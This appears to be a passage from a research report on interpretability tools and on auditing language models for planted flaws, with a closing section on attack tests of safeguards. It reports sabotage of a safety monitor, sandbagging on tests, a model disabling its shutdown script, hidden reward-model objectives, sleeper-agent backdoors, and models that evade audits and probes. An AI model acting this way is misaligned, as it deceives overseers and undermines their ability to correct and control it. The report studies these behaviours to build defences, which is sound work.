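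Probes are fairly well suited to a company that wants to watch for a known danger, because they take little compute and don't depend on a general theory of how the model works. They do need labelled examples of the danger, which are easier to collect for harmful requests than for a model's hidden aims.

### Patching and steering

Researchers have to change a piece of information inside a model to find out whether the model uses it. In activation patching, they might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and record its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the one from the earlier run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the pasted activation carried information about the landmark.

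Researchers usually measure how patching changes the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Suppose Paris leads by 4 points in the Eiffel Tower run and trails by 4 in the Colosseum run, and patching the Colosseum run gives Paris a lead of 2. The patch has then closed 6 of the 8 points separating the two runs, or 75%. Repeating the measurement over many layers and tokens maps where the information travels.

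Such a map can understate a component's importance, because when researchers disable one part of a network, later parts may compensate for it. Google DeepMind lists this self-repair among the reasons interventions do not give clean information. Pasting in an activation may also put the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

Steering changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction that represents a concept and α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0%. When its researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not provide a better one. Nanda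 (2025), who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for trying simple methods early.

The 8% does not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering can have side effects, and Google DeepMind says that verifying that the behaviour changed because of evaluation awareness is a core difficulty. One way to check is to steer with random directions of the same size, which should have less effect. Some directions also have more influence than others. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel and colleagues found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

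### Attribution graphs

Patching shows that an activation matters but not how the model produced it. An attribution graph traces the steps from input to output on one prompt. To build one, researchers train transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate the computation of the MLP layers instead of reconstructing an activation. They then replace the MLP layers with the transcoders and hold attention fixed at its values from the original model's run.

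With these changes, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. A feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.4 to a later feature contributes 1.2 to it. The researchers compute these contributions for all the features active on the prompt, drop the weak ones and draw the rest as arrows between features.

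In 2025, Anthropic used this method to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began writing. Changing such features and observing the output can confirm that an arrow in the graph reflects a real influence.

The graph describes an approximation of the model. It includes an error term wherever the transcoders fail to match the original layers, and it doesn't show why the model's attention heads focused on particular tokens. Anthropic's researchers said at the time that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

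### Activation oracles

Researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues built on this work when they introduced activation oracles in December 2025. An activation oracle receives a recorded activation and answers plain-English questions about it. Developers train it on activations from texts that contain the answer, such as a set of instructions to the model, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. Its answers improve if they also train it to reconstruct the surrounding text.

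Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on information that was not in the input text. They trained new facts into a model and found that an oracle could recover those facts from the activations, although it had never been trained on activations from a model altered this way. Across four tasks, their best oracles matched or beat earlier white-box methods.

Developers have the fewest certain answers to train on for the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether the model is trying to deceive someone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard this as a limitation of all methods of this type, because the training data are narrow and users have to trust that the skill carries over to other questions. An oracle might also work out from the activations what the text was about and then answer from its own interpretation. That answer could be sensible but have little to do with how the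 original model interpreted the text.

### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, the tool that detected unstated evaluation awareness in Claude, are trained without labelled answers. They use two copies of the model. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, turns z into an estimate ĥ of h. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

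The reconstructor copy learns by ordinary regression, with the real activation as its target. The verbaliser copy learns by reinforcement, because its output is text, which can't be adjusted in small continuous steps. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Neither copy can do its job at first, and without preparatory training the verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both on summaries of text that another Claude model had written. They measured success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The preparatory training raised this fraction to about 0.3 or 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

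The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The preparation and a penalty for drifting too far in style keep the text close to ordinary English. Neither guarantees accuracy, which the researchers checked by intervening.

In one check, the researchers repeated the carrot couplet experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the end of the opening line mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the lines were garbled. The description had evidently captured, though imperfectly, something the model used.

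The researchers ran another check on the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in other languages. For one message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

The fabrications in the descriptions tend to stay close to the subject. When the text is about a dynasty, for example, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace each part of a description back to the part of the activation that led to it, and that the verbaliser may invent the thought a monitor is looking for.

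### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is the tool that listed "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario. Researchers compute it directly from the model, without a second language model that could make things up. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by how a small change to the residual stream at a middle layer would affect the model's output.

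For a small nudge, the change in the final layer is roughly proportional to the nudge. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records the proportions, with one entry for each pair of an earlier and a final number. On a single prompt, the table mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with whatever it is doing in that text. The researchers therefore average over positions and over 1,000 prompts, and count effects on later tokens as well as the current one:

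J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the model's final step, which turns a stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words this activation tends, on average, to make the model say at some point. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" during the count, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", though none of these words appeared in the reply.

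The strongest evidence that the lens finds something real comes from experiments that alter the patterns it reads. Suppressing all the patterns the lens can read left the model fluent but worse at complex reasoning within its activations. In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding patterns undid most of the improvement.

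The lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, although extensions cover some longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the patterns the lens reads, so it can miss a danger that is present in the model.

In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mainly discard the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

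Outsiders can test the technique on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. Anthropic also asked an outside researcher for a public review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts the main claims and expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)" in practice, for example to suggest explanations of odd behaviour during an audit, which is a more modest role than certifying that a model is safe.

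### Whether to aim for full understanding

Mechanistic interpretability researchers originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides this work into splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. A complete account would cover inputs that nobody has tried, which no set of tests can do.

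Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability could help against jailbreaks. Developers now discover jailbreaks only by trial, so they never know how many remain. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from Goodfire, a startup that specialises in the field, points out that anyone who holds a network can inspect all of its weights and activations. The theorems on planted triggers show, however, that a defender with a complete description of a circuit may still have no feasible way to find a trigger hidden in it.

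In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal, having found its own and others' progress disappointing. Autoencoders still made large errors that showed no sign of going away. Most techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, which involved large models, long chains of thought and agents using tools. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who summarised Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

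The team now starts from a safety problem and picks a measurable task as a proxy for it. It tries simple methods before complex ones, including methods that do not examine the model's internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, which could have been a sign of self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions seemed to be the cause. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

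One of several objections in the replies to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was that this kind of planning drives out important science, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. The team concedes in its post that this might be true and that its members disagree about it, but argues that curiosity-driven research already attracts too many people, so the next researcher does more good on a practical problem. An author of "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" thought, by contrast, that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of that agenda in 2021 because he doubted it would work.

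*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the new standard is biased. Methods that examine a model's internals take a lot of resources, and if researchers judge them only by whether they beat less demanding alternatives on a task, researchers will stop doing work that improves understanding but doesn't beat those alternatives. This is a fair worry for a research field, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a method now, who needs to know whether it beats the alternatives.

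Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. It now gives priority to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new studies of how models think at coarser levels of description. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other systems have taken harmful actions against real people and computer systems, and investigators want to know what a model was computing when it acted.

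Neither team says full understanding is impossible, and Google DeepMind wants some researchers to keep pursuing it. But governments should not plan on getting a complete account of a frontier model from either team soon.

### The argument that networks are already legible

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a case for the older ambition in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he helped to find. In his view, most neurons have an understandable function, and researchers can study them directly without training a second network to untangle them.

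Cammarata first studied InceptionV1, the image-recognition network from which the classic examples came. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of these neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Under superposition, the smaller networks should instead have packed unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

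Other examples turned out to have simpler explanations. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata concluded that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. He and Chris Olah had also found a circuit that seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons, where later layers could recover it. When Cammarata looked again, no later neuron used that combination.

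He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative) in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, have one main function. He estimates that about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons' functions expanding. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

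Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. He explains that the percentages depend on what counts as one job rather than two, and on how many weak activations are included. The 2023 figure came from a different model and different tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the networks themselves have changed.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises supporting evidence from a companion study by Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss, the measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. That suggests that a few neurons do most of the work on any given token. Yet a small average loss can conceal a large effect on rare inputs, and rare inputs are where a backdoor or a hidden goal would show. testingthewaters raises a related point about the purpose of the field.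 Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate what models will do in situations outside their training data, and labels based on familiar text may not help there.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, had already found such labels hard to write. Automatic descriptions of neurons were often imprecise, and improving them took long and costly exchanges with another model, so Transluce trained models to write better descriptions cheaply. Its experience supports Cammarata's view that poor tools made neurons look more confusing than they were. It also shows why a plausible label needs testing before anyone relies on it.

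*Media Monitor* reports two sceptical replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing what a million neurons respond to helps with interpreting each step of a computation but does not explain the computation as a whole. Neurons are also only part of the model. The residual stream, which probes and lenses read, has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so the directions for different words have to overlap there regardless of how the neurons behave. A persuasive next step would be to test neuron labels against a linear probe on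 a practical task, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders.

### From one behaviour to a whole model

Researchers usually choose which behaviours to study in the laboratory, often because a behaviour is striking or because a method worked on it. One good case is enough to show that a model can do something. The couplet showed that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans ahead, and the same result in Opus 4.6 showed that planning was not limited to one model. Neither result shows how often models plan or whether they plan in more serious matters. To learn how much of a model's behaviour a method can explain, researchers would have to pick behaviours at random and report the failures too. Attribution graphs made a quarter of prompts clear, which is closer to such a measure than any single success, but Anthropic's researchers also chose those prompts.

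Safety decisions often depend on the claim that a model does not have some dangerous property. For example, a developer might think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and test it with a tool that finds such goals 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4% (0.04 ÷ 0.94). With a tool that finds them 99% of the time, it would fall to about 0.1%.

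None of the experiments above measures that detection rate. The variance an autoencoder explains is not a substitute, because a hidden goal might account for very little of it. Researchers can estimate the detection rate only on models whose flaws they already know, so they plant flaws and ask other people to find them.

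## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a model. A second team, which does not know what the fault is, then has a limited time to find it. The organisers know the answer, so they can measure how often auditors succeed and how much each tool helps. Some games include harmless models, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by calling every model dangerous.

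### Anthropic's game of 2025

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game that several later studies reuse. They trained a version of Claude to please reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on fake documents describing 52 biases that all such graders supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

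VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it is unclear which of the two mattered, and the result is not a clear win for white-box methods. The human auditors also could not replay the game once they knew the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to replace them, which could start afresh any number of times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Both interpretability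 tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent.

The agents' main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it helped the agents find the answer only when its own training data included the fake documents. It may therefore have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which is little use to an auditor who doesn't already have them.

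### The same game without the training data

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same flawed model to new auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some agents had a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, and others had a sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained both tools only on generic text. Listing the model's odd habits did not count as success, because an agent had to find their root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

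Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without any training data, which Anthropic had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. They also beat the baseline agents when both could search the full training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool over the answer and found descriptions of this as a case of "known reward model biases".

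When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the fake documents, searching alone worked well and the tool added nothing. Agents did worse when they had the full training data, because they assumed that the fault came from post-training and mostly searched the wrong files.

This is good evidence that a white-box tool can find something the auditor has no documents about. But it covers only one flaw in one model, and the researchers knew roughly where to look. They read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Outputs from tools trained on a later layer included particular biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unknown flaw would not have this hint. The researchers also had to extend the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, and the tool did not significantly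 increase the number of odd habits agents found.

### A saboteur that does not hide

Anthropic has also tested whether its pre-release audit would catch a model that openly sabotages the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added two benign models to the test. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return empty results.

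An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance that the model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated agent's scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid this evidence. The researcher found the sabotage by reading transcripts of the worst-scoring conversations rather than by examining activations.

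Three out of three is a small sample, compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The saboteurs also made no attempt to avoid detection, and some stated their goal in their written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose slightly poor work could pass for honest mistakes, or one that behaves well whenever it recognises an audit.

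### Deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder auditing game about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer could release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a password. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd, harmless habits meant to mislead the auditors.

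The auditors, a team of three or four people, first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them. They classified only one correctly, which is worse than chance. They wrongly flagged all three benign models and described Cedar, a sandbagger, as "the only model that should be deployed". The opposing team had trained Cedar, a large model, to imitate a smaller one, so its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weak model. One of the benign models was a small model padded to look bigger, and the auditors suspected it because it performed worse than its size suggested.

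Most of these errors came from reading transcripts and from trying prompts that might raise a model's scores. Random, unrelated prompts sometimes raised the benign models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'.

In the next phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained four of the five, each on one correct solution to a test question, and checked whether the model's score on the whole test jumped. This exposed Cedar and helped to clear a benign model, but the team still judged only two of the five models correctly. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before trying the method on those. A later check showed that Oak's score would have risen by about 35 percentage points.

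Training on a single example restored the sandbagging models' full performance on every task where Taylor and colleagues tried it. It was less reliable for detecting sandbagging, because it sometimes improved benign models too. If training brings out everything a model can do, a developer who mainly wants to know how dangerous the model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

### A benchmark of 56 models

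These games involve very few models, so one lucky guess can change the result. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it tried each set of tools 16 times on each model.

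The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, some of which took the flawed model out of its usual role as an assistant. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than conversation.

White-box tools improved audits of some models and worsened audits of others, depending on how the researchers had planted the flaw and trained the model not to disclose it. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with conversation alone.

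| How the flaw was planted | Training against confession | White-box tools, on average | Black-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of safe replies | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | Best tool reached 86.6% |
| Documents describing it | Safe replies rewarded, confessions penalised | Down 3.5 points | Same tool reached 82.6% |
| Demonstrations of it | Examples of safe replies | Almost no change | Modest gains |
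| Demonstrations of it | Safe replies rewarded, confessions penalised | Down 3.8 points | No tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

Black-box tools came out ahead, although the comparison might have been expected to favour white-box tools because the training against confession used the kinds of prompts that black-box auditors try. One behaviour, a bias against AI regulation, shows why the choice of baseline matters. On one version of this model, conversation alone revealed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, a large gain over conversation alone, but an activation oracle reached 14 and two black-box tools reached 15.

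The weakness was partly due to the agent, which often failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming by hard-coding the expected answers, the autoencoder identified features for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may lessen as agents improve. Noisy tools can also mislead. Steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it produced false confessions of misalignment.

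The benchmark is lenient about wrong guesses, because the agent could name ten possible behaviours and succeeded if any one was right. Every model also had a flaw to find. The results therefore provide little evidence about false accusations, which badly lowered the auditors' score in the sandbagging game.

Later work supports the finding that no white-box tool helps everywhere. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped to uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Success with black-box tools correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model stated its bias. Black-box audits thus work best on models that state their flaws, which a dangerous model may well not do.

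### Probes for deception and hidden triggers

Early results on probes were encouraging. In January 2024, Anthropic reported that models with hidden malicious behaviour, which it called sleeper agents, could keep that behaviour through safety training. Three months later, it found that simple probes could detect when such models were about to behave maliciously. But researchers had planted the backdoors in these models, and a probe that works on one planted trigger may not work on other kinds of deception.

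The sandbagging game was a harder test of this. The auditors told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world, and trained a probe to tell the two apart. They then applied the probe to science questions, coding, hacking exercises and games, although none of its training examples involved deliberate failure at a task.

The probe carried over surprisingly well to Cedar. On many tests, its deception scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for a trusted model, and they fell when the researchers supplied the password. The pattern was not entirely coherent, however, because in tic-tac-toe the scores were higher when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

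The probe failed on Oak, scoring the model no higher when it was sandbagging than when it wasn't. It also gave false alarms on a benign model that had learned to overuse double negatives. Another benign model seemed deceptive only because the auditors had compared it with too narrow a set of ordinary conversations. Taylor and colleagues still think probes were arguably the best method in the phase without training, but the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

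After the game, the researchers trained a more specific probe on examples from a weaker model they had told to sandbag. It did about as well as the general probe. The new probe's scores for Cedar were raised on hacking exercises and tic-tac-toe but not on a broad reasoning test where Cedar was also sandbagging, and it missed Oak.

Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful requests had generalised almost perfectly to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Labelled examples of hidden deception are harder to get, so the auditors had to use examples of pretended deception. They also needed examples in which the model was certainly honest, to establish a normal score, but nobody can guarantee that a suspect model was honest. As with anomaly detection, a model that was already deceptive in those examples would look normal.

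The game's rules favoured the probes. The opposing team could train models to defeat black-box detectors but not white-box ones, although earlier research had shown that models can be trained to defeat white-box detectors too. The results therefore apply to a developer who keeps the probe out of training, and provide little evidence about how the probe would perform on a model that has learned to evade it.

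Probes may still catch flaws that tools producing verbal descriptions miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even where mechanistic methods can detect it.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

One objection to all these auditing games is that planting a flaw may leave traces that natural flaws lack. Researchers usually plant the flaw by briefly training a finished model on data about one behaviour. This can change the activations in a concentrated way, and a white-box tool may detect that change rather than anything typical of misalignment.

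In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in different ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In the most realistic version, they mixed the quirk into the data for an open model's original post-training instead of adding it at the end. They also made 96 further models by training clean ones to imitate a model with the quirk.

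Results from the white-box tools (activation oracles, steering and two lenses) varied greatly with the training method. They should have been about equal across all the versions if the tools measured only whether a model had the quirk. The tools often did worse on the realistic version than on the standard ones, and usually much worse on the imitators. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that current planted-flaw models are doubtful stand-ins for natural ones. Their models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were benign, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. But the study casts doubt on using any single detection rate as an estimate for real flaws.

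Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. Cedar was trained directly on when and how to fail, so it didn't have to plan its failures in writing. A model that began sandbagging without such training might have to reason about which tests to fail and how badly, and that reasoning could be visible in its chain of thought. Several of the other models with planted flaws were trained extensively in concealment, which a model with an accidental flaw would not have been. However, a capable model with its own reasons to hide might adapt to the audit, which password-locked models don't do.

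The evidence does not show which effect is larger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures how much a tool improves an agent's predictions, and says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. One real case suggests caution, because METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some mild misaligned behaviours that the company's alignment assessment had missed.

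### How much a clean result is worth

Nanda argues that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but that finding nothing is only weak evidence that it isn't. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the audit was to find a flaw if the model had one.

The results of Sheshadri and colleagues give a rough estimate of this. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the flaw resembled the kind that was easiest to find, the best tool would detect it 86.6% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance to about 1.5%. If it resembled the hardest kind, on which the average success rate was 22.2%, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Nobody knows which kind a natural flaw would resemble, so it is unclear how reassuring a clean result should be.

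Marks told VentureBeat that a developer could give a model to people with a proven record of finding hidden goals, and that their failure to find one would provide some assurance. A clean result from such auditors is worth more than one from untested auditors. However, their record would need to include flaws as well hidden as the ones that matter, and the variation between training methods makes it hard to know whether it does.

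Auditors can also repeat the search and use several different tools, as Anthropic did when it pooled its agents' findings. This helps most when the searches miss different things, and much less when they all miss the same thing, for example because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. When AISI found no research sabotage in three Claude models, it warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage only when confident of success, which AISI's method might not catch.

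Developers can sometimes remove a danger without detecting it. Training the sandbagging models on one correct example restored their abilities, whether or not the auditors had identified them as sandbagging. This method works where someone can supply a correct answer, which is harder for open-ended research. For Oak, the improvement on one task did not carry over to another. A model that detects when it is being trained could also perform well during training and then underperform elsewhere.

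Nanda's claim about positive findings also needs qualifying. In the sandbagging game, the auditors were at least 90% confident that each of three models was sandbagging, but none of them was. When the researchers later examined an unmodified Llama model with a sparse autoencoder, the most active feature on the tests represented refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. A suspicious activation is a reason to investigate further, but it is much weaker evidence than a transcript of a model disabling a safety monitor.

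## Attack tests of safeguards

A successful attack on a safeguard is easier to interpret than a suspicious activation. If a tester gets a model to give detailed help with a chemical weapon, the safeguard has failed, regardless of what the model was computing. A failed attack is about as ambiguous as a clean audit, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Its value as evidence depends on who tried, for how long, and with what access.

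### Four threats

| Threat | What the attacker controls | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user's side of the conversation | The model gives help it should refuse, in enough detail to be useful |
| Prompt injection | Some of the material an agent reads | The agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's |
| Poisoned training data | Some of the text a developer trains on | The model misbehaves when a trigger appears and passes ordinary tests |
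| Tampering with weights | A downloaded copy of the model | The copy gives help that the original refused, without losing much ability |

In October 2025, AISI published work with Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute suggesting that data poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. A developer who misses the poisoned text has to find the resulting backdoor in the finished model, and auditors have had difficulty finding flaws planted in models.

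Testers care most about universal jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon has many questions, needs detailed answers to most of them, and can't tell right answers from wrong ones. So a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use to such a person, whereas a universal one in effect removes the safeguards. Testers disagree about how much an attack must achieve to count as universal, so their results are hard to compare directly.

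### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training process. The developer looks for weights θ that solve

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, L is the loss, Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over all training examples. For each example, the developer searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed example, and the search starts again with the new weights.

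A small classifier shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies each of ten numbers by 0.5, adds the results and blocks the input if the total is above zero. An attacker who can shift each number by up to 0.1 can lower the total by at most 10 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. A harmful input with a total of 0.4 can then get through, but one with a total of 0.8 is still blocked. Training on shifted examples tends to produce weights that keep the totals of harmful inputs above zero even after the worst shift. In a large network, nobody can compute the worst shift exactly, so developers train against the worst one they can find, and a more thorough search may later find a worse one.

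For images, Δ is usually a small ball around the original, as in randomised smoothing. This doesn't carry over to language, because an attacker can't change words by adding a small amount to them, and no ball around a request contains all its other wordings. The correct answer y can also change as someone rewords the request. A question about making a poison may turn into one about ordinary toxicology, and no formula marks the point where it does.

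When Sharma and colleagues graded attacks on their own system, many of the best-scoring attempts had reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that earned points because of their length. They think many of these answers would have helped an attacker much less than the scores suggest.

Developers of language models get around the problem by using another model as the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful attacks. Δ is then in effect the set of inputs GPT-Red can find. To test whether the resistance extends to other attackers, OpenAI used a separate attacker model, kept out of training, to write half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests. Astra's refusal rates were high across these tests.

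### Refusals and reasoning

Ordinary refusal training starts with a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. The model first learns to imitate good replies to both. It then writes several replies to each new request, and a grader gives high scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Without the harmless requests, the model would learn to refuse anything that mentions a poison or a password.

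Reasoning gives the model more computation for deciding whether to comply with a request. Before it answers, it can write out which rule applies, what the request would achieve, and whether an elaborate story hides a request for something forbidden. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this and thinks it helps them resist attempts to bypass the rules. Longer reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive.

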